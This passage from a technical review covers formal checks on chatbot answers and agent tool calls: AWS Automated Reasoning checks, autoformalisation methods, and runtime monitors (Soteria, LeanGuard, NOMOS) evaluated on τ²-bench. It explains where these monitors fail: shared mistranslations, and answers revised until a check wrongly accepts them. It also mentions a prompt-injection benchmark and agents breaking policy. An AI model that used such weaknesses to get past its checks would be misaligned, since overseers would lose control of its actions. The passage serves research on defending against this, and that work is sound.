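If all three models translate the chatbot's answer as "the visitor cannot enter", ARc gives that claim a confidence of 1. If one model writes "can enter" instead, ARc returns two claims, with confidence 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold requires all three models to agree, so both claims are ambiguous. ARc then shows the two translations and a case that fits only one of them, rather than trying to choose the safer translation as some other systems do.

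One translation can also support another without being supported by it. Suppose the answer is "since you have at least $50, you can enter", and one of the three models mistranslates 50 as 40. If $40 is enough, then so is $50, so all three translations support the claim about $50 and its confidence is 1. Only one translation supports the claim about $40, so its confidence is 1/3.

### What agreement cannot rule out

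Three translators can make the same mistake, especially since they all have to use the same variables. In an example from AWS's documentation, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is genuine, all three translators would leave out the word "fake", their translations would agree, and ARc might find the claim valid.

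Agreement also does not reveal errors in the policy model. In the park example, the tax applies to what the visitor spends, which is $32.125 with 15 credits, but the wording "final expense" could also mean the whole admission fee of $38.125. Suppose the policy model applied the tax to the whole fee. The visit would then cost $35.94 with 15 credits, and no other number of credits would bring it below $35.75. The solver would prove that $35.40 is not enough, and ARc would return "valid" with a confidence of 1.

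In the earlier checks, a missing constraint let bad plans through. But ARc passes an answer only if the rules prove it, so a missing rule usually makes it reject more answers. The dangerous errors are invented rules and rules that are too broad, because they can let wrong answers pass.

A rule extracted without its exception is too broad. An airline policy that An and colleagues studied first rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, but later allows refunds for passengers who were denied boarding. ARc extracted both rules but did not connect them, so it returned "impossible" for a question about denied boarding, which alerted the reviewers to the conflict. If ARc had missed the second rule, it would have found "you are not entitled to a refund" valid for these passengers.

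### Results on ConditionalQA-logic

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions in which the check approves a wrong answer. This makes soundness a rate, whereas in logic a single false proof makes a system unsound.

They tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. To create wrong answers, they removed conditions, reversed claims or combined contradictory ones. The resulting set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct answers and 186 that a check should not approve. They ran each item three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had reviewed. The judge in the table is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the policy and classified the answer without a solver:

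| Method | Correct: approved | Correct: refused | Wrong: approved | Wrong: refused | Soundness | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, 3 of 3 agree | 169 | 962 | 10 | 548 | 99.4% | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| ARc, 2 of 3 agree | 191 | 940 | 14 | 544 | 99.2% | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 814 | 27 | 531 | 98.4% | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| One judge | 400 | 731 | 35 | 523 | 97.9% | 6.3% | 35.4% |
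| One judge, extended thinking | 622 | 509 | 49 | 509 | 97.1% | 8.8% | 55.0% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the check approved, and recall is the share of correct answers that it approved. Requiring three translations to agree cut the number of wrong answers approved from 27 to 10, but also cut the number of correct answers approved from 317 to 169.

A check that refused every answer would score 100% on soundness but have zero recall. Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are wrong, so approving everything would score 67% on this test but 95% for a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time. An and colleagues chose the measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, and they report recall alongside it.

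Most of ARc's advantage over the single judge comes from approving fewer answers. Keeping a random 41% of the judge's 435 approvals and refusing the rest would leave about 165 correct answers and 14 wrong ones. That gives a soundness of 99.1% and a recall of about 15%, nearly the same as ARc's. Of the answers ARc approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 8.0% for the judge. With so few errors, this difference could be due to chance. Unlike the judge, ARc returns the rules behind a verdict, which a reviewer can check.

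An and colleagues spent several hours correcting the airline's policy model, then compared it with the original on 62 statements and question-answer pairs. Recall rose from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0. This is weak evidence that the corrected model avoids wrong approvals, because the test included only 18 wrong answers and the researchers had used about two-thirds of the items while making their corrections. Some problems also required a decision about what the policy meant. Under the policy, for example, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund after a five-hour delay, but it is unclear whether this includes those who took the delayed flight.

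### Revising answers until they pass

A chatbot can use ARc's findings to revise an answer and submit it again. In the park example, adding "if you buy no credits" would make the answer valid. ARc would accept it even though telling the visitor to buy 15 credits would be more helpful, because ARc tests only whether an answer follows from the policy.

On reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from answers that ARc had initially classified as satisfiable. Ambiguous answers improved less, often because the policy model had two variables with overlapping meanings, a problem that rewording the answer could not fix.

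On ConditionalQA-logic, where nobody had reviewed the policy models, ten rounds raised the share of accepted answers from 10.5% to 23.6%. With an older Claude model as the only judge, the share rose from 42.0% to 99.8%. These figures come from the checks themselves, so they do not show how many answers became correct. As with the repair loops in OptiRepair, repeated attempts may produce an answer that the check wrongly accepts.

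Human annotators had found that the documents did not answer 14 of the questions, which makes these questions a better basis for comparison. After the revisions, the single judge approved answers to all 14, a panel of three judges approved 9, and ARc approved 1.

### The service in 2026

AWS made the service generally available in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In An and colleagues' paper, the figure above 99% is soundness. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4% on ConditionalQA-logic with three agreeing translations.

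According to the documentation, ARc only reports its findings. The customer's software has to decide whether to send the answer, revise it or ask the user for more information, so an application that ignores the findings gets no protection. ARc does not detect instructions hidden in the text it checks, and it accepts only English. In An and colleagues' version, each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average.

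AWS made two changes in 2026 to make policy models easier to correct. In February, it added links from each rule and variable to the source document (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). In June, it added a tool that edits a policy model until it passes the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). A model that passes can still be wrong about cases the tests do not cover, so a person should check the edited rules against the source document.

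In December 2026, AWS previewed Greenlight, a separate service for AI agents. It turns plain-language policies into rules and checks the rules for gaps and conflicts, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, unlike ARc, Greenlight blocks actions that break the rules.

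### Translating the logic back into words

Round-trip verification is another way to test a formalisation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a language model to translate a rule into logic, the logic back into words, and those words into logic again. An SMT solver then checks whether the first and last formulas are equivalent. If they differ, a language model identifies the first step that changed the meaning, and the system repairs that step and redoes the later ones, up to three times.

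They tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The percentages of rules whose two formulas matched were:

| Rules | Translator | Model that finds the faulty step | No repair | Starting again | Repairing the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | Claude | 44.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 |
| Traffic | GPT | GPT | 61.3 | 84.7 | 82.7 |
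| Traffic | GPT | Claude | 61.3 | 84.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife | Claude | Claude | 62.3 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Wildlife | GPT | GPT | 67.1 | 85.5 | 78.9 |
| Wildlife | GPT | Claude | 67.1 | 85.5 | 94.7 |

GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step, mostly because of the prompt. It attributed 83% of the traffic failures and 97% of the wildlife failures to the first translation. The prompt included an instruction to examine the steps in order and stop at the first error. When Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction, the share attributed to the first translation in a first round of diagnosis fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife.

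A higher match rate does not necessarily mean better formalisations, because only a repair to the first step changes the formula that the system will use. In Claude's run on the traffic rules, about three-quarters of the repairs were to the second or third step. Such repairs make the formulas match without changing the original one, so they can remove a false alarm but not correct a wrong rule.

In a blind review, one of the researchers judged 13 of 14 matching formalisations and 8 of 11 non-matching ones to be faithful. The other four had minor errors. Most of the mismatches in this sample were therefore false alarms, but 25 rules are too few to estimate how reliable a match is.

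The round trip is also poor at detecting omissions. If the first translation drops "in the low season" from the park's fee rule, the text produced from it will omit the season too, and so will the second formula. The formulas match, and the park appears to charge 75% all year. Only the first translator in a round trip works from the original text, whereas all three of ARc's translators do, so one of them can include a phrase that the others missed. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a check that compares meaning clause by clause in both directions, which could expose such an omission.

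### Testing the logic on examples

Semantic self-verification (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025, *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*) tests each constraint on concrete cases. A language model writes one example that the constraint should allow and one that it should forbid, and the solver checks that the first is consistent with the constraint and the second is not.

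In one puzzle from a law school admission test, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty formalisation requires this for at least one type of machine instead of every type. It correctly allows Stacy to repair radios while Yolanda repairs televisions, but it also allows both to repair televisions. The second example exposes the error, and the system returns it to the language model, which tries to correct the constraint.

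With GPT-4, the method raised accuracy on the law school puzzles to 71.3%, from 43.0% for an earlier system that also used a solver. It also marks an answer as verified if every constraint passes its examples:

| Test set | GPT-4: share verified | GPT-4: verified answers correct | GPT-3.5: share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school puzzles) | 21.7% | 94.0% | 0% |
| FOLIO | 25.0% | 98.0% | 1.5% |
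| LogicalDeduction | 43.7% | 100% | 0% |
| PrOntoQA | 66.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| ProofWriter | 75.2% | 98.7% | 16.2% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling found that the apparent errors with GPT-4 came from wrong labels in the test sets, so every verified answer was correct. This is stronger evidence than soundness alone because it covers only the answers that passed. But only about 50 answers passed on the law school puzzles, so the true error rate there could still be several percent. The puzzles also state all their rules precisely, which most company policies don't.

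With GPT-3.5, five wrong answers passed. In two of them, the examples did not cover the error. One of these formalisations treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, which only an example of someone who was nice but not kind would have revealed. Two others contained constraints that the problem had not stated. In the fifth, the model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the constraint and the example.

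Only some examples can show which reading of the park's tax rule is correct. An adult who pays the regular $50 fee without credits owes $55 whether the tax applies to the fee or to the visitor's spending. The senior with 15 credits owes $35.34 under one reading and $35.94 under the other. A language model that misread the tax rule could also calculate the wrong total for its example, but a receipt from the park would show the correct total.

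## Choosing a safe reading of an ambiguous rule: entailment graphs

Under either reading of the park's tax rule, a senior with 15 credits who brings $35.94 can enter and the park receives at least $35.34, so neither has to know which reading is right.

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, apply similar reasoning to formal rules. A formula that a check enforces must be sufficient, meaning that everything it admits satisfies the rule (E ⊆ T). A formula that somebody relies on as an assumption must be necessary, meaning that the rule implies it (T ⊆ E). Neither formula has to match the rule exactly. For example, a payment service that enforces an authentication rule needs a sufficient formula, while customers who assume that the rule holds need a necessary one.

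Logicians could already derive weakest sufficient and strongest necessary conditions from a formal theory, for example with the methods in *Computing Strongest Necessary and Weakest Sufficient Conditions of First-Order Formulas* (Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas, 2001). Acar and Goldweber instead start from a rule in English and choose among formulas that a language model has written.

### Why the most common reading may be unsafe

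A language model that formalises the same rule several times may produce formulas with different meanings. A system can choose among them by majority vote, using a solver to group equivalent formulas and taking one from the largest group. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) combined this kind of agreement with a score for how closely a formula, translated back into words, matches the original statement.

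A vote fails when one mistake is more common than the correct answer. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a model formalise a small programming task. The program must find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 formulas, 5 were correct, but 8 shared the error of accepting −1 for every list. A check based on the largest group would pass a program that wrongly returns −1 when such a position exists.

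On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, voting accepted a formula for 73% of tasks, although the initial candidates included a correct one for only 39%. Dai and colleagues instead have the model write each specification in two formal languages with different structures, and accept it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This method accepted a formula for only 30% of tasks, but a larger share of those formulas were correct. Shared errors remained common, with two wrong versions agreeing 21.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% for two wrong formulas in the same language.

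Voting also doesn't account for which mistakes are dangerous. One AWS rule requires a web service to log all its "methods", the types of request it accepts. Of the ten formulas that Acar and Goldweber collected, four required logging only if the service had any methods, and three also required the service to have at least one method. Majority vote chose the looser formula, but only the stricter one is safe to enforce, because AWS treats a service with no logging configured as a violation.

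### Ordering the readings by strength

Acar and Goldweber's main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might read "authenticated" in at least five ways:

| Reading | Requirement |
|---|---|
| TLS + token | Every request uses mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates, and carries a signed token authorising payments |
| TLS + address | Every request uses mutual TLS and comes from an approved internet address |
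| TLS | Every request uses mutual TLS |
| Credential | Every request carries valid credentials, such as a certificate, token or key |
| Credential on arrival | Every request that actually reaches the service carries valid credentials |

The last two readings differ for a new service that has received no requests. It meets "credential on arrival" automatically, but it meets "credential" only if its settings enforce the check.

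One formula is stronger than another if it implies the other but not the reverse. A solver compares every pair, and the system draws an arrow from each stronger formula to each weaker one. The result is an entailment graph. Leaving out the arrows that skip a step, it looks like this:

- TLS + token → TLS → credential → credential on arrival
- TLS + address → TLS

The two strictest readings are not comparable, because neither a token nor an approved address implies the other. The solver also needs the fact that a certificate counts as a credential, since "TLS" would not imply "credential" without it.

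### Searching downward for a formula to enforce

Suppose the service runs on a trusted internal network with no outside compliance requirements. The search starts from the two strictest readings, both of which satisfy the rule. At each arrow, a language model judges whether the extra cases that the weaker formula admits also satisfy the rule:

| Step | Extra cases | Do they satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
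| TLS + token → TLS | A certificate but no token | Yes |
| TLS + address → TLS | A certificate from an unapproved address | Yes |
| TLS → credential | A valid key but no certificate | Yes |
| Credential → credential on arrival | No standing check, but no request has arrived without credentials | No |

The search stops at "credential", so the service can accept any valid credentials and does not have to require mutual TLS.

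If u is the stronger formula and v the weaker one, v admits every case that u admits, plus the extra cases v ∧ ¬u. So if u is sufficient, v is sufficient exactly when all the extra cases satisfy the rule. The solver supplies the formulas, and the language model describes the difference in English and looks for a counterexample. The system asks the model five times and moves to the weaker formula only if a majority of the answers are "yes".

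The same graph can be reused in other settings, but the answers change. Suppose the service handles card payments on an open network, under a security standard that requires proof of authorisation. The model then rejects the step from "TLS + token" to "TLS", so the search stays at "TLS + token". "TLS + address" is ruled out because no list of approved addresses covers all legitimate customers.

### Searching upward and finding what is unclear

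A customer needs the strongest formula that the rule guarantees. The upward search starts from the weakest reading and uses the model to check at each arrow whether the rule also guarantees what the stronger formula adds. On the internal network, the rule implies "credential on arrival", but it is unclear whether the rule also requires a standing check before any requests arrive. The model outputs "no", so the customer should rely only on "credential on arrival".

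Each search can end with several formulas, which Acar and Goldweber call a frontier. Let S be the statement that at least one formula on the sufficient frontier holds, and N the statement that every formula on the necessary frontier holds. A case that meets S complies with the rule, and a case that fails N violates it. The ambiguous cases are those that satisfy

N ∧ ¬S

together with any known facts about the setting. Adding candidates or facts can only shrink this set if the model's answers are correct.

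For the internal network, the formula describes a service that has no standing check but has received no request without credentials, such as one that nobody has connected yet. The question for a person is therefore whether the rule applies before the first request arrives. If it does, the service should enforce "credential". If not, "credential on arrival" is enough. The three settings that Acar and Goldweber work through give these results:

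| Setting | Safe to enforce | Safe to rely on | Question left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | TLS + token | TLS + token | None |
| Internal network | Credential | Credential on arrival | Does the rule apply before any request arrives? |
| Two independent layers required | TLS + token or TLS + address | TLS | Does another kind of second layer count? |

One entry in the last row looks wrong. A token and an approved address are also two independent layers, so the requirement does not guarantee mutual TLS. A customer who relied on mutual TLS could be mistaken. The ambiguity formula would not reveal this, because a service with only a token and an address fails N and so counts as a violation.

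Acar and Goldweber have not tested whether such questions help people. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a related experiment on 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. For 12 of them, a solver found disagreements among five formalisations. One recurring cause was overlapping ranges, such as "0 to 200" and "200 to 400", which leave it unclear how to treat 200. After the system clarified the wording, all the formalisations agreed, but this does not establish that the new wording means what the engineers intended.

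A model can also mistranslate a good answer into logic, as *Eliciting Specifications* (2026) found for program specifications. An entailment graph sometimes avoids this, because a yes-or-no answer can select an existing formula. But if the answer is "a hardware key counts, but a password does not", someone still has to write a new formula.

### The guarantee and the candidates

Acar and Goldweber prove that if every "yes" from the language model is correct, each formula on the sufficient frontier is safe to enforce and each formula on the necessary frontier is safe to rely on. The downward search in the proof starts from a formula that admits nothing and is therefore trivially sufficient. Each correct "yes" then leads to another sufficient formula.

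A wrong "no" only stops the search early. For example, if the model wrongly decides that a key is not enough on the internal network, the service will require certificates and turn away some legitimate clients. A wrong "yes" is more dangerous, because if the model accepts the step to "credential on arrival", the check will approve a new service that never asks for credentials.

The guarantee holds even if none of the candidate formulas is correct. If they are all too weak, the model should reject each one, and the search should report that it found no sufficient formula. Agarwal's conservative merge lacks this protection because it never compares a candidate with the rule. If it finds only the outdated minimum order of 100 units, it adopts that figure. The graph search would check whether every order of at least 100 units satisfies the contract, and a correct "no" from the model would rule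 the figure out.

However, the model can give that answer only if its input includes the addendum that raised the minimum, so the graph search depends on having the right text even though it doesn't need the right formula in advance.

Enforcing all the candidate readings at once is the logical counterpart of taking the strictest number. This is safe if at least one reading is sufficient, but it can be far too strict. For card payments on an open network, it would require every customer to have an approved address.

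### Results on AWS rules

Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 safety rules for AWS resources, with Claude Opus 4.6 writing ten formulas for each. For 44 rules, all the formulas were equivalent, which left nothing to choose between. For the other 20, an expert judged the selections after deploying test configurations to see how AWS behaved:

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Returned nothing |
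|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal self-consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same model without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In universal self-consistency, a language model is given all the candidates at once and asked to pick the most consistent one. In the version without the graph, the model judges each whole formula separately, and the system returns the weakest one the model accepts. The model's answers contradicted each other for three rules, where it accepted a weaker formula but rejected a stronger one that implied it.

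The graph's 18 matches matter because a method could avoid unsafe selections by being very strict. But with only 20 cases, a method that makes unsafe selections 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making none, and the difference between none and two could easily be due to chance.

In a larger test, Acar and Goldweber added two altered versions of each rule and asked for ten distinct formulas per statement. This gave 152 statements with competing readings. A language model reviewed the graph's selections and flagged 13 as too weak, and the researchers confirmed all 13. In 10 of these cases, none of the candidates was sufficient. In the other 3, the language model had wrongly answered "yes" during the search.

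Two of the three errors involved a rule requiring an encryption setting to be "ENABLED". The selected formula also accepted "enabled", which does not turn encryption on. In the third, a rule about program code ended with "Node.js and Python only". The model treated this as limiting the rule to those two languages, so the formula accepted a Java configuration that AWS cannot deploy. Acar and Goldweber expect that giving the model AWS's technical specifications would prevent all three errors, but they have not tested this.

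The true number of unsafe selections may be higher, because nobody inspected the ones that the reviewing model did not flag. That model was also more lenient than the expert in the 20-case study, where it accepted 75% of majority vote's selections and the expert accepted 44%.

### What the proofs cover

Acar and Goldweber checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proofs cover the rule for each step, both searches, the division into compliant, violating and ambiguous cases, and the safety guarantee. They hold for any set of candidates, but they cannot show that the language model interpreted an English sentence correctly.

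The tested program also differs from the search in the proof by treating the strictest candidates as sufficient without querying the model about them. It therefore returned an unsafe formula for each of the 10 statements with no sufficient candidate. If those count as failures, the program was safe in at most 139 of the 152 cases (91%). Acar and Goldweber's figure of 149 (98%) counts them as abstentions, which the program should have returned but did not.

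Adding the missing question would close this gap but could make the method less useful. The question requires the model to assess a whole formula, as in the version without the graph, where the model rejected every candidate for 6 of the 20 rules. If it gave the same answers at the start of the graph search, the search would return nothing for those six rules.

To estimate how often a "yes" is correct, Acar and Goldweber treated the expert's formulas as the true rules and had a solver check the 30 "yes" answers from the 20 cases. It found 22 correct and 1 wrong, and could not decide 7 because some relevant facts were available only in English. The wrong answer did not affect the final selection.

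For downward steps alone, 15 of the 16 answers that the solver could decide were correct. The searches were short, with about one accepted downward step per rule. At an error rate of 1 in 16, a search with five accepted steps would include a wrong one about 28% of the time if errors were independent, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on a single observed error.

As with ARc's translators, agreement does not rule out a shared mistake. All five answers agreed on 86% of the questions, but Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote the formulas and judged the steps. For the 44 rules whose formulas were all equivalent, the program had no steps to check, so it would have accepted a shared misreading.

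## Tool calls checked before an assistant makes them: Soteria, LeanGuard and NOMOS

ARc checks a chatbot's answers, but an assistant with access to a company's systems can also act by making tool calls, which are requests to run a function such as "cancel this reservation" or "refund this payment". The text of a call is rarely enough to decide whether the policy allows it. For example, "Cancel reservation RES123" may comply if the assistant has confirmed that the customer booked this morning and has not yet flown, but it breaks the policy if the assistant skipped those checks.

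Soteria, LeanGuard and NOMOS, all from late 2026, check tool calls against formal rules before they take effect. Their developers tested all three on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Each team used different models and wrote its own rules, so the scores are not directly comparable.

### Rules about one call and rules about history

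A precondition must hold before a tool runs, and a postcondition must hold afterwards if the tool works properly. A payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that it returns a confirmation number.

Company policies also contain history-dependent rules, which concern the order of calls and the results of earlier ones. *Soteria* formalises the rule that an assistant must check for flown flights before cancelling roughly as follows:

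∀c ∈ Cancel ∃d ∈ NoFlown: d ≺ c ∧ d.id = c.id ∧ d.result = true

Every cancellation must come after a check on the same reservation that found the customer had not flown any of the flights. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier reservation lookup, so the assistant cannot invent it.

A language model drafts these rules from the policy and the tool descriptions, and people then compare them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per test set and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules for the three sets. Here, the extracted feasible set E contains the sequences of calls that these rules allow, and the true feasible set T contains those the actual policy allows.

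### Proving a plan safe before the first call

Soteria has a language model write its plan as a small program with branches. Suppose the airline allows a cancellation within 24 hours of booking if no flight has been flown, and the model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is 24 or less, cancel. Otherwise, refuse the request.

Dafny, a program verifier that uses the solver Z3, builds a formula Σ for each step of the plan. Σ describes what must be true when the plan reaches that step, given the branches taken and the postconditions of earlier calls.

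Dafny first checks that each call meets its tool's precondition. If g is the condition for taking a branch and P is the precondition of the tool called on that branch, Dafny must prove Σ ∧ g ⇒ P. For example, if the cancellation tool requires a valid reservation number, Dafny must prove that the number is valid from the plan's inputs and the earlier lookup.

It then checks that the plan cannot get stuck. Every step must be reachable, and at least one branch must be open in every case. The example passes because the result is always either at most 24 or more than 24. If the second branch applied only after 48 hours, neither branch would be open for a booking made 30 hours ago.

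The last check covers the policy. Dafny adds a call log to its model of the plan and tests every rule at every possible end point. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains no check for flown flights, so the proof fails. Soteria sends the broken rule back to the language model, which can add the missing check. The rule also requires that check to pass, so the new plan must refuse to cancel if it finds a flown flight.

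A successful proof covers every result that the tools' postconditions allow, such as a booking made 3 hours ago or one made 300 hours ago. To keep the number of paths finite, Soteria does not allow loops. It also lets the planner reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. In one test, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

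If no plan passes after eight retries, Soteria uses the one with the most complete proof. Relying on that proof alone would be unsafe, but Soteria also checks each call during execution.

### Checking each call during execution

The assistant is a language model and may not follow the plan, so a monitor checks each call before it runs. The monitor adds the proposed call to the log and evaluates the rules. It needs no solver because the calls so far and their results are already known.

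Suppose the assistant tries to cancel RES123 right after looking it up. The monitor finds that the assistant hasn't checked for flown flights, so it blocks the call and returns the reason. The assistant also has a simplified version of the plan showing the remaining steps, so it can run the missing check and try again. If the check finds no flown flights, the monitor allows the second attempt.

Soteria aborts the run if a tool's result violates its postcondition, because the proof relied on that postcondition. By then the call has already taken effect, so aborting only prevents further damage.

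The monitor accounts for most of the safety gain. These are results on 50 airline tasks, where success means completing a task without breaking a rule:

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verified plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
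| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

A proof about a plan gives little protection if the assistant can depart from the plan. The monitor can block a forbidden call but cannot make the assistant take a required later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. The plan check ensures that such steps appear on every successful path, and the monitor checks at the end of the task that none are outstanding.

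With Claude Opus 4.6, the results for Soteria and for the same model without any guard were:

| Test set | No guard: completed | No guard: completed without violations | Soteria | Cost per task, no guard | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | $0.97 | $0.43 |

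Much of the retail gain came from the plan prompting the assistant to act. Without the plan, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and often passed the customer to a person instead. On Toolathlon, Soteria completed fewer tasks than the unguarded model, but these totals do not show how many of its refusals were wrong. Soteria costs more in conversations, where it writes a new plan at each turn, than on Toolathlon, where each task needs only one.

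Soteria had no violations with any of the four models tested, but the researchers counted violations using the same rules the monitor enforces. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The lack of violations therefore shows that the monitor enforces its rules, but not that the rules match the policies.

### LeanGuard: a proof about the checker

The software that applies the rules can also contain mistakes. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) address this by writing both the rules and the checker in Lean. They prove that, for every possible history, the checker allows a call exactly when the rules' formal meaning allows it. Lean verifies this proof once, when the policy is built, so individual calls need no new proof.

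LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no rule produces an error. Without the last condition, LeanGuard could allow a call because data was missing. For example, "the order is not cancelled" might count as true if the order's status were missing.

The rules can refer to the previous event, to any earlier event, or to a condition that has held continuously since some event. LeanGuard also records an approved call before running it, so if a refund request times out, the assistant cannot send a second one on the assumption that the first failed.

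Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks. At least 33 forbidden calls took effect without a check, and none did with LeanGuard. The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason and a hint. The decrease to 70.9% was not statistically significant. LeanGuard rejected 164 calls only because of two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's policy, so many of these rejections were probably false.

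LeanGuard was also tested on DTap, a benchmark in which attackers put harmful instructions in the user's request or in text that the assistant reads. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of normal tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Most of this loss occurred because the assistant was given no permission to change anything. In the telecoms part of DTap, where normal tasks rarely require changes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and the completion of normal tasks was unaffected.

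High block rates can mislead for the same reason. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) compiled an 88-rule medical policy and replayed recorded runs through it. In one set of ordinary tasks, the rules blocked all 89 runs that tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence of broad coverage, but a check that refused every change would score the same, and they did not measure how many tasks an assistant could still complete.

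### Repairing a refused call

LeanGuard's developers also built a search for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable. If a customer has spent $60 of a $100 budget and the assistant proposes spending $70 more, the search might reduce the amount to $40. The search tries a fixed list of edits and returns one only with a proof that the rules allow it. Unlike OptiRepair, it changes the proposed call and leaves the constraints alone, so it cannot succeed by deleting a rule.

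Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to a value in the call, and the search repaired 88 of these in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of the repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The other refusals needed something an edit could not provide, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval.

The researchers ran this search only after the conversations had ended, so it is unclear whether it would help an assistant complete more tasks. A call that the policy allows may also differ from what the customer wants. For example, proving that the policy allows a $40 purchase does not show that the customer would accept it, so somebody has to specify which edits preserve the customer's intent.

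### NOMOS: rules that cannot work

*NOMOS* addresses the earlier problem that many rules extracted by a language model cannot work. For each policy clause, the model chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools it applies to. The list records which tools can satisfy each condition and which arguments the condition uses. A program can then find many errors by comparing names, without a solver.

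From five extractions of each policy, NOMOS repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Reads an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Requires confirmation for a lookup that changes nothing | 5 | 0 |
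| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |

In one retail example, the policy requires the assistant to authenticate the customer before anything else. The extracted rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up the customer's identity, so no conversation could start. NOMOS exempted those two tools. After it merged duplicates and dropped candidates that appeared in too few of the extractions, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained.

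These checks examine one rule at a time, so two rules can block each other. For example, one might forbid looking up a reservation before verifying the customer's identity, while the other forbids verifying identity before looking up the reservation. A solver could detect this by checking whether any permitted sequence reaches either step.

A rule can also work as written but misstate the policy. One telecoms policy tells the assistant to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue. NOMOS replayed recorded conversations and found that this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Such a replay takes little effort, but it cannot reveal errors in situations missing from the recordings.

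The researchers measured violations with a separate set of handwritten rules:

| Domain | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS | Tasks completed without NOMOS | Tasks completed with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither difference in completed tasks was statistically significant. The violation rates depend on how one reads the policy's confirmation rule. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without NOMOS fall to 36.8% and 13.6%.

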